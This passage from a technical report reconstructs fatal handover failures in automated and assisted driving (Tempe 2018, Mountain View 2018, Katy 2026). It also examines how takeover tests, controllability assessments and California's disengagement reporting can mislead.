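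Corrections can also be collected without waiting for natural failures. ROVE started some runs partway through the task to get more varied situations, and Recova's agent looks for failures in simulation. LfDI learns from unsupervised crashes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. A machine gate can call a person before the trouble is obvious, although it will miss errors that resemble what the policy was trained on. For a car that already drives well, a sensible plan would be to find likely mistakes in simulation and have attentive, trained drivers correct them early on a test track. Customers' takeovers would still help reveal situations nobody had thought to simulate, even when their steering is a poor example to copy.

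## Reconstructing crashes in which the handover failed

Engineers can learn from the corrections people make, but in the worst failures nobody makes one. Investigators then have to work out from logs, video and phone records why neither the person nor the car acted in time. The most detailed public work of this kind comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

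### Building a timeline

An investigator starts at the impact and works backwards. Nearly every device in the car records the impact, so the investigator can also use it to align logs whose clocks differ. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, combines data from the driving system with cabin video, phone records and tests at the site. These sources cover different steps of the handover.

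| Step | What the investigator needs to know | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | When the system detected the hazard, and what it classified it as | Sensor and software logs |
| Alert | Whether the car warned the person, and how early | Interface logs |
| Attention | Whether the person was watching the road | Cabin video, phone records, steering torque |
| Response | How soon the person acted after seeing the hazard or hearing the alert | Video matched with control logs |
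| Control action | Whether the person steered or braked correctly and hard enough | Pedal, steering and speed data |
| Fallback | Whether the car braked or stopped by itself | Braking commands and software settings |

The timeline should also include people's accounts of what happened, but these need checking. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using a tablet connected to the driving system just before the crash. But the tablet had logged no input from her for 19 minutes, and her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

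Video can also misrepresent what a driver could have seen. In the car's forward-facing recordings, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the recording suggested. A police officer driving the car towards a colleague in similar dark clothes could see her from 194 metres away, although the officer was looking for her and moving at only 5 miles an hour.

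To judge whether anyone could have prevented a crash, the investigator also has to find the last moment at which braking would have worked. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a stops within v² / 2a. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in

v / 2a

seconds. The Tempe car was doing 44 miles an hour, or 19.7 metres per second, and police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Full braking would therefore have stopped it in time if it had begun 1.1 seconds before the car was due to reach the pedestrian, ignoring the moment the brakes need to build up force.

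Several steps usually fail in the same crash, because each is there to catch failures in the others. Investigators can change one step at a time in the reconstruction and work out whether the crash would still have happened. The resulting list of missed chances to prevent the crash is more useful to a designer than a single cause.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, at which it would drive mapped routes by itself. During testing, an employee sat at the wheel to correct it.

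The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The NTSB reconstructed what the system did next.

| Time before impact (s) | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement | Car or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Operator already looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
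| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
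| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Suppression ends, alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator starts to steer |

The system predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from the usual goal of that type of object. For a vehicle in a lane, that goal was to follow the lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", and predicted that the object would stay put. The woman was walking across the road, but the system kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

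The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But it also explains that the system could recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks and might predict a crossing from their movement if their classification stayed the same. The repeated loss of her earlier positions therefore seems at least as important as the missing rule about where people cross.

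When the system did recognise an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber called this action suppression and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The system was meant to use the second to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

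Removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed only from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. The logged speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour, but Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast, which by the same arithmetic would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 miles an hour.

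The Volvo's own emergency braking could have done better, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports its main result. In that test, a standard XC90 avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber later resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

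The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer almost at the moment of impact and braked 0.7 seconds later. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. The two-second figure assumes that an attentive operator would have noticed the pedestrian only after the car came out of a bend. It also looks slightly low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time available. A car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so the figure should be about 2.6 seconds.

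That would probably have been enough, though on Volvo's test track some drivers who were watching the road still hit an object that appeared about three seconds ahead.

### Uber's supervision of its operators

The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

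Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed this operator's videos, and Uber couldn't document how often it made random checks.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to log events, and using one operator let the company run more cars. But the second operator could also spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road. The remaining operator now had to do some of the logging while driving. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

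The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Putting the operator's failure first may make her phone use seem more decisive than it was. Uber had given one person a monitoring task that people do badly, rarely checked whether she was doing it, and removed most of the safeguards that could have compensated when she wasn't.

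### Mountain View, March 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The barrier stood behind the gore, the paved triangle where an exit lane separated from the motorway.

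The timeline comes from *Is Automated Driving Part of a Safe System Approach?*, slides by NTSB board member Graham (2023), and from an account of the findings in the trade magazine ISHN.

| Time before impact (s) | Speed (mph) | Distance to barrier (m) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 64.3 | 228 | The Tesla followed a car about 26 metres ahead |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 171 | Autosteer turned left towards the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
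| 3.9 | 61.9 | 114 | The Tesla no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | The Tesla hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier |

The car accelerated as cruise control ordinarily does, but in a place where it should not have. The driver had set a speed of 75 miles an hour, and the car had been going slower only because of the traffic ahead. When it no longer detected the car in front, it sped up, which increased its kinetic energy at impact by about 31 per cent.

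The forward-collision warning gave no alert, and automatic emergency braking didn't activate. The driver didn't brake or steer. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2018), Tesla said that he had about five seconds and 150 metres to act, which fits the logged positions. He could have stopped the car in time by braking hard as late as roughly two seconds before impact. Steering back into the lane would have been easier, but he first had to notice, without any alert, that the car was leaving it.

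ISHN reports that a game was open on the driver's phone screen during the trip, and that Autosteer detected no force from his hands in the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the game had probably distracted him. A phone log can't show where he was looking, but the log and his lack of any reaction together make distraction a reasonable inference.

He also knew that Autopilot had trouble on this part of the road. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that it had steered left towards the same area a few days earlier, that he had caught it in time, and that he had told relatives the problem had happened there more than once. Ignorance of the system's limits therefore can't explain the crash, and seeing a system fail evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will be watching the next time.

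The NTSB found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. Autopilot used the force on the steering wheel to measure the driver's engagement. KQED reports that Ensar Becic, an NTSB specialist in automation and human performance, called this "a poor surrogate measure". Graham reports that the car gave the driver two visual warnings and one audible one during the trip, but it could not detect that he was looking at a phone.

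The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors' *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* disputes part of the NTSB's diagnosis. It argues that the driver was inattentive rather than distracted, because distraction means a diversion from a task the person is already doing and he had largely stopped supervising. It also suggests that his familiarity with the car may have led him to trust it too much, although the NTSB had ruled out familiarity as a contributing factor.

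The choice of word can affect what an investigator recommends. One who writes "distraction" may recommend blocking phone games, while one who writes "inattention" has to ask why the driver felt able to stop watching. The NTSB did ask, and listed overreliance on Autopilot alongside the distraction. The Institute's point about familiarity seems right, although the driver's earlier interventions show that he can't simply have trusted the system blindly.

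### The US Autopilot investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found the same pattern in hundreds of Tesla crashes. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to be in use. It set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

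| Type of crash | Number | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | Mostly detection and attention |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor | 145 | Control, and sometimes recognition of the conditions |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver's own input had switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 | The handover itself |

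The last column is an interpretation of NHTSA's groups. In the 111 accidental switch-offs, drivers took control without meaning to. For example, a driver might try to turn the wheel slightly to satisfy the hands-on check, but push too hard and turn off the steering assistance.

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA found that the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Most people in takeover experiments respond in well under five seconds once something alerts them, but many of the drivers in these crashes had only the view through the windscreen to alert them.

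The counts can't give a crash rate because NHTSA had no matching figure for the distance driven safely with Autopilot. They are also incomplete, because Tesla learned mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB warned that drivers would continue to misuse Autopilot unless Tesla improved its monitoring (The Christian Science Monitor, *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*). In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot (The Straits Times, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, 2026). The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks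 when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to respond.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another into whether the recall was enough. Cars with the new software had already been in 20 reported crashes, and the regulator's own early tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so that part was least likely to protect the drivers who needed it most. The crashes don't prove that the recall failed, because the update could have prevented others.

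The update addressed the driver's attention more than the car's detection, and the car still can't warn about a barrier it doesn't detect. NHTSA's later investigations of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, also concern the system's performance. In March 2026, the agency escalated an inquiry into 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system might not detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it, according to The Straits Times.

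### Katy, June 2026

At about 8.03 pm on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who had minor injuries, told the sheriff's office that he had been using the car's driver-assistance technology (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). Early coverage often presented the crash as a possible software failure.

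The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), contains the latest official findings. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down. The street had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour and ended at a junction where the car had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour.

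Fortune (2026) reported that these findings suggest the software was not to blame. That is a fair reading of the final seconds, and the driver's statement can also be true, since he may have overridden the system while it was engaged. But the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and in its preliminary report it doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal, what the car had been doing just before, or whether the car was still sending steering commands.

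A pedal log records how far the pedal moved, but not what the driver intended. A driver who pressed the accelerator while trying to brake would produce the same record as one who meant to speed up, and might press harder when the car didn't slow. At a plausible acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, going from 30 to 70 miles an hour takes about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver kept the accelerator pressed even after the impact, according to The Straits Times. This is consistent with a pedal mix-up, deliberate acceleration or a medical emergency.

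Investigators would need the earlier part of the log to choose between them. If the car had just made an odd movement, the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal while trying to correct it, in which case the system's behaviour would have triggered a failed takeover. If the car had been driving normally, something else would have been the cause. In either case, better hazard detection by the driving policy would not have helped in the last seconds unless the car could refuse the driver's command.

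### Where each handover broke

| Step | Tempe | Mountain View | Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in use | Uber's experimental system, intended as Level 4 | Autopilot, Level 2 | Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Level 2, overridden by the driver |
| Detection | Object detected at 5.6 s, path wrongly predicted | No response to the barrier | Not reported |
| Alert | 0.2 s before impact | None about the barrier | Not reported |
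| Attention | Operator looking down until about 1 s before | Driver probably using a phone | Not reported |
| Response | Steering at 0.02 s | None | Accelerator fully pressed, reason unknown |
| Control action | Too late to matter | None | Car accelerated to over 70 mph |
| Fallback | Braking suppressed, Volvo system off | Emergency braking did not activate | Not reported |

In both Tempe and Mountain View, the person behind the wheel was the last effective safeguard and wasn't watching. A takeover request issued when the trouble began would have given each of them several seconds to respond, but neither system detected that a human needed to take over. Uber's system, in the Tempe crash, had enough sensor data to track an object for more than five seconds, so better software could have given the operator that time. In Mountain View, an alert issued when Autosteer began to leave the lane would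 have come 5.9 seconds before impact.

The cases also call for different repairs. Uber could restore the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking without improving its path predictions. Tesla could monitor drivers' eyes, but a driver who looked up at the wrong moment would still have to notice a gentle turn to the left. In Katy, a limit on sudden acceleration in a residential street might have reduced the speed, but it would need careful design because drivers occasionally have to accelerate hard to escape danger.

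### What the records leave out about training

None of these investigations establishes that a system had left the region its training covered. To show that, investigators would need to compare the crash scene with the system's training data, which companies rarely release.

The Tempe crash comes closest to showing a system outside the region its training covered. The NTSB found that Uber's design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is direct evidence of a gap in the system's rules for predicting movement. The finding doesn't show that Uber's recordings lacked such pedestrians. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so the company may well have had many examples. The car was also within its declared operating conditions. It was on a mapped route and a dry road, travelling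 at no more than 45 miles an hour, and Uber allowed testing at night.

In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB blamed "system limitations". Autopilot's repeated errors near the same barrier suggest a consistent weakness rather than a random fault. Unusual lane markings, too few training examples of such junctions, or a limit in the software that combined the sensors' data could each have caused it, and the public timeline doesn't show which did. In the Katy crash, the driver's input accounts for the car's speed, and the preliminary findings don't cover how the policy would have handled the junction.

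Replaying the recorded scene through the software can help reconstruct a crash. Uber did this with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. But engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so the test is weak evidence about pedestrians in other situations. A better test would also run the version that crashed, and vary the person's clothing, speed and position to find where the software's predictions begin to fail.

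Investigators can reconstruct a failed handover only if the car has recorded enough data. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that no US rule requires manufacturers to record how an automated system operates. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* says that the lack of such a rule was again an issue in the investigations of two fatal Ford crashes in 2024. At a minimum, a useful record would contain the software version, the objects detected, every alert, and the driver's inputs for perhaps 30 seconds before impact. A recording that began five seconds before the Tempe crash would have missed both the first detection and the moment the operator looked down.

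### The 2025 Florida verdict

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so courts have to divide responsibility without them. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S had reached down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a young woman beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

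The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had monitored those drivers poorly and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers prevent use outside the intended conditions and monitor drivers effectively. Tesla replied that the driver alone was to blame. He had admitted looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla said no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

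Tesla said that it would appeal, citing serious legal errors and irregularities at the trial. It also argued that the punitive damages were unjustified and that evidence about its handling of crash data and Elon Musk's public statements had prejudiced the jury. Its warning that such verdicts could discourage safety technology has some merit, since a driver who searches the floor for a phone might well crash without Autopilot too. But the manufacturer of a system that needs constant supervision can foresee that some buyers won't supervise it, and can restrict where it works. The jury's division of responsibility is consistent with both arguments.

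## Testing whether a recovery arrangement works

In Tempe and Mountain View, investigators learned which steps had failed only after somebody had died. Manufacturers and regulators want to find such weaknesses beforehand, but the detector, the alert and the driver can each do well in separate tests and still fail together. The usual statistics can also mislead, and some improve when supervisors stop paying attention.

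### Why the steps need a joint test

Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of the situations in which a car needs help, its alert reaches 95 per cent of drivers, and 95 per cent of the drivers it reaches avoid a crash. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three work is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

About one situation in seven therefore goes wrong, although no separate test showed a failure rate above one in twenty.

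The steps probably do not fail independently, because the same strange scene can defeat the detector and confuse the driver. A network may mistake the pale roof of an overturned lorry for sky, and a driver who looks up may also need several seconds to recognise it. Suppose each of the three steps works 99 per cent of the time in ordinary scenes, which are nine-tenths of the total, and 59 per cent of the time in strange ones. Each step still averages 95 per cent. The whole chain works 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if failures were independent, because the failures fall in the same scenes, but it fails about four times in five in the strange scenes.

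Shared failures do more harm when the driver is the backup for the detector, as at Level 2. If the detector and the driver each miss 5 per cent of hazards independently, they both miss the same hazard 0.25 per cent of the time. With the mixture of scenes above, they both miss it about 1.7 per cent of the time, almost seven times as often.

The steps also affect one another. A driver's 95 per cent success rate may come from an experiment with seven seconds' warning, and it no longer applies if the detector reacts four seconds late. Frequent false alarms can also teach drivers to ignore a genuine one. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, therefore recommend assessing the driver, the vehicle and its automation as one system. They add that drivers can switch on many systems outside the conditions they were designed for, so a test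 confined to those conditions would miss some real use. They acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply, because general criteria are too vague and specific ones multiply quickly. Testing each step separately still helps show which one to repair.

### The controllability test

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, rates how well drivers can react in time to avoid harm after a fault. It calls this controllability and divides it into four classes, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). The class helps determine how strict the safety requirements for the electronics must be, so manufacturers benefit from showing that drivers can handle a fault.

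One way to show this is to recruit ordinary drivers, stage the fault without telling them what to expect, and count how many avoid a collision. If only 85 per cent of drivers could cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all would is 0.85²⁰, or about 0.04. A manufacturer whose participants all succeed can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 85 per cent of such drivers would. The number of successes needed, with no failures, is

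n = log(1 − confidence) / log(success rate claimed)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Success rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Successes needed without a failure | Chance of passing if 99% of drivers can cope | Chance of passing if 99.9% can cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 (20 in practice) | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% | 97% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% | 94% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | 74% |

To claim that 99 per cent of drivers can handle a fault, a manufacturer needs 299 participants to succeed without a failure, or 473 participants if one fails. Even a car that 99.9 per cent of drivers can handle would fail the 299-person test about a quarter of the time. Few manufacturers can afford to run tests this large for every fault and every version of the software, so they often rely on expert judgement for the higher claims. EUCAR, the European car makers' research council, accepts either method for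 final approval in its code of practice for automated driving (2022). However, experts who know which fault is coming can't test how they would react if it surprised them.

The small test is also fairly easy to pass by luck. A design with which one driver in ten crashes would pass the 20-person version about 12 per cent of the time. If a manufacturer tested five designs that only 85 per cent of drivers could handle, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one passed. An assessor who sees only the successful test cannot tell that other designs were tested.

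A pass also applies only to the kind of driver and situation tested. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver, but a Level 3 user may be watching a film. On Volvo's test track, 55 of 76 drivers avoided the object after half an hour of faultless automation. At that success rate, all 20 drivers in a 20-driver test would avoid it about once in 640 tests. If the object had appeared in the first minute, while drivers were still alert, the same car might well have passed. The result also depends on how success is defined, since a driver who avoids the object by swerving into an occupied lane has not handled the situation safely.

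Westerhuis and colleagues describe another approach, which scores each drive and tests whether the average is acceptably close to a safety threshold. It needs between 156 and 397 tests for a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation, depending on how much risk of error the assessor accepts. They suggest that the usual 5 per cent risk of approving an unsafe system may be too high. Their method uses information that a pass-or-fail result discards, but the average can be good even when a few drivers would have crashed.

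*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes rating cars that can't rely on a driver on the system's own fallback and on how well other road users can predict the car's behaviour. The second rating makes sense because a driver behind a car that suddenly stops also has to cope with the failure.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode after the system detected a failure or when safety required it. The number of miles driven per disengagement is easy to compare, but it can improve without any change in the software.

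Suppose a company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 10,000 miles on motorways. If they drive 50,000 miles in each setting, they record 55 disengagements, or one per 1,800 miles. The next year they drive 10,000 miles in the city and 90,000 on motorways and record 19 disengagements, or one per 5,300 miles. The rate has improved almost threefold because more of the miles were on motorways, although the cars are no better at driving.

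Companies also had some discretion over which disengagements to count. Google (2016) explained that its test drivers sometimes took over for a smoother ride or to help traffic flow, and that its software often handed back control when nothing had failed. The rule could reasonably be read as excluding these cases, but a more cautious company might have reported some of them. Counting disengagements can also give test drivers a reason to wait when they should take over.

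The final reports covered just over 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published them, it warned that they were not designed for comparing companies (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026)). They left out testing in other states, simulation, Level 2 systems and all driving under commercial deployment permits, so a company's most mature service could be missing from its reports.

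California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 and no longer requires the reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the rule's wording was narrower. If the regulator and a company could read the rule so differently, the totals were probably never comparable.

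The new reports cover more specific events, but each has a blind spot.

| New report | What companies count | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver after a malfunction or loss of performance | A confident mistake by a system with no recognised fault |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives them | Long stops that a remote assistant ends with advice |
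| Hard braking during testing | Braking harder than 5 m/s² that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | A car that should have braked and didn't |
| Distance | Miles driven in testing and deployment | How difficult those miles were |

The gap in the reports on system failures matters most when a policy is outside its training coverage, because it may then steer towards a barrier without anything having malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A test driver's correction for safety counted under the old rule, but under the new one that may depend on whether the company considers a wrong decision a system failure.

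Counting hard braking may discourage sudden braking for false alarms, but a company could also lower the count by making its cars less likely to brake. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe would have lowered it.

The California State Assembly reports that during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. It also says that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not meet the new definition of an immobilisation. For those that do, the reports must include the length of the stop, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. That information should reveal fleet-wide failures much better than a disengagement count.

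### How the other measures can mislead

Interventions per hour can fall while the danger grows. Suppose a robot gets into 100 dangerous situations in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 98. After retraining, it gets into only 60, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches 45. Interventions have fallen by more than half, but uncorrected dangerous situations have risen from two to 15.

Average takeover time can also fall when takeovers get worse. Suppose 90 drivers respond in 2.5 seconds and ten in eight seconds, for an average of 3.05. If a fainter alert went unnoticed by the ten slow drivers, and researchers counted only those who responded, the average would fall to 2.5 seconds. A shorter time budget can also reduce the average. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given less time reacted sooner but handled the car worse.

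Minimum time-to-collision partly reflects what happens after the first response, but it covers only gaps that are closing. A car following five metres behind another at 120 km/h has no time-to-collision while their speeds match. If the car in front brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide half a second after the follower starts braking. Software that followed more closely but matched speeds more smoothly could therefore improve this measure while making crashes more likely. The measure also fails if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, and it doesn't count the danger when a driver avoids that vehicle by swerving into another.

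Crashes are the outcome that matters, but severe ones are so rare that a good record can be luck. Swedish motorways see one severe crash per 126 million kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than this, a fleet would have to drive about 377 million kilometres without a severe crash. A system twice as dangerous as manual driving would still have a one-in-five chance of completing 100 million kilometres without one. Strictly, the count must also restart after any update that changes how the car drives.

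Minor crashes give faster feedback, but counting only those that were legally the automated car's fault could leave out many that its sudden braking helped to cause. The California State Assembly cites a finding that 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

### Designing a better test

Participants should face the critical event unexpectedly, after long, uneventful use. Westerhuis and colleagues recommend testing how drivers react to infrequent dangers as well as what they know. Each person can be properly surprised only once, so collecting 299 first responses after half-hour drives would take about 150 hours of driving. Collecting them after a month of ownership would be far more expensive.

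A manufacturer could run a large takeover test after short drives and a smaller one after months of use, to check whether longer use makes drivers slower to take over. It could also send owners an occasional takeover request on a quiet road. These requests would reveal drivers who are asleep or no longer respond, though they wouldn't show how people handle an emergency.

A comparison group should drive the same car manually through the same event. If nearly everyone in both groups avoids the hazard, the test was too easy to show much. If both groups crash equally often, the automation may not be the cause.

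Engineers should also inject faults, and where they inject them determines what they test. Triggering the takeover request by hand tests only the alert and the driver. Corrupting the camera image also tests the detector, and removing an object from the software's list of detected objects shows whether drivers notice a hazard that causes no alert. EUCAR recommends testing system limits, failures and ordinary transitions, with precautions for participants on tracks or public roads. Engineers can start before the automation is finished. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, for example, imitates a hands-free system on the road. Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, so independent testers should choose some scenes that the developers haven't seen.

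The results should include the slowest responses and every participant who never responded. Wang and Zhou note that Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting full distributions of takeover times. Small samples can miss the slowest drivers. A group of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from the slowest 5 per cent. Testers need 299 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including someone from the slowest 1 per cent.

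With robots, engineers can also replay the same moment with and without the intervention, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did in RESCUE by restarting a simulator from saved states. Shen and colleagues ran whole tasks in matched pairs and derived the share of its existing successes that a policy must keep for supervision to be worthwhile:

r ≥ 1 − (1 − b)s / b

Here b is the policy's success rate on its own and s is the share of its failures that supervision rescues. In the test, the policy had to keep at least 68 per cent of its successes under supervision, and it kept 90 per cent. With the same rescue rate, a policy that succeeded 95 per cent of the time on its own would have to keep almost 98 per cent. In a separate check, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still missed their goal after the supervisor stepped in, so a better alarm alone would not have fixed most of them.

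Testers can compare versions of the system by assigning drivers to them at random, since a driver who has been surprised can't be returned to their earlier state for a second test. They can also use logs from real interventions to simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. This separates interventions that prevented a crash from those that were unnecessary or made things worse, though the result depends on how well the simulation predicts other traffic. Testers should also examine a random sample of driving without interventions, since it may include dangerous moments that nobody noticed.

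### What an assessor should ask for

| Evidence | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Joint tests from the first sign of trouble to a stable recovery, including scenes the developers had not seen | Steps that work separately but fail together |
| First responses to a surprise after long, uneventful use, with a manual comparison group | Drivers who have stopped watching or are waiting for the car to act |
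| The same tests with the alert late or missing | Dependence on a warning that an undetected hazard would not trigger |
| Every participant's result, including the slowest and those who never responded | A time budget that suits only the average driver |
| All rounds of testing, with the software version used in each | A lucky pass after several failures, or approval based on software no longer in use |
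| Replays of interventions and of randomly chosen uneventful driving | Interventions that do harm, and dangers that nobody noticed |
| Event counts with their definitions, by road type and weather | An improvement that comes from easier miles or narrower reporting |
| A trial in which many vehicles need help at once | Too few remote assistants for a failure across the whole fleet |
| Monitoring of owners' skill, trust and misuse after sale | Supervision that gets worse as people grow used to the system |
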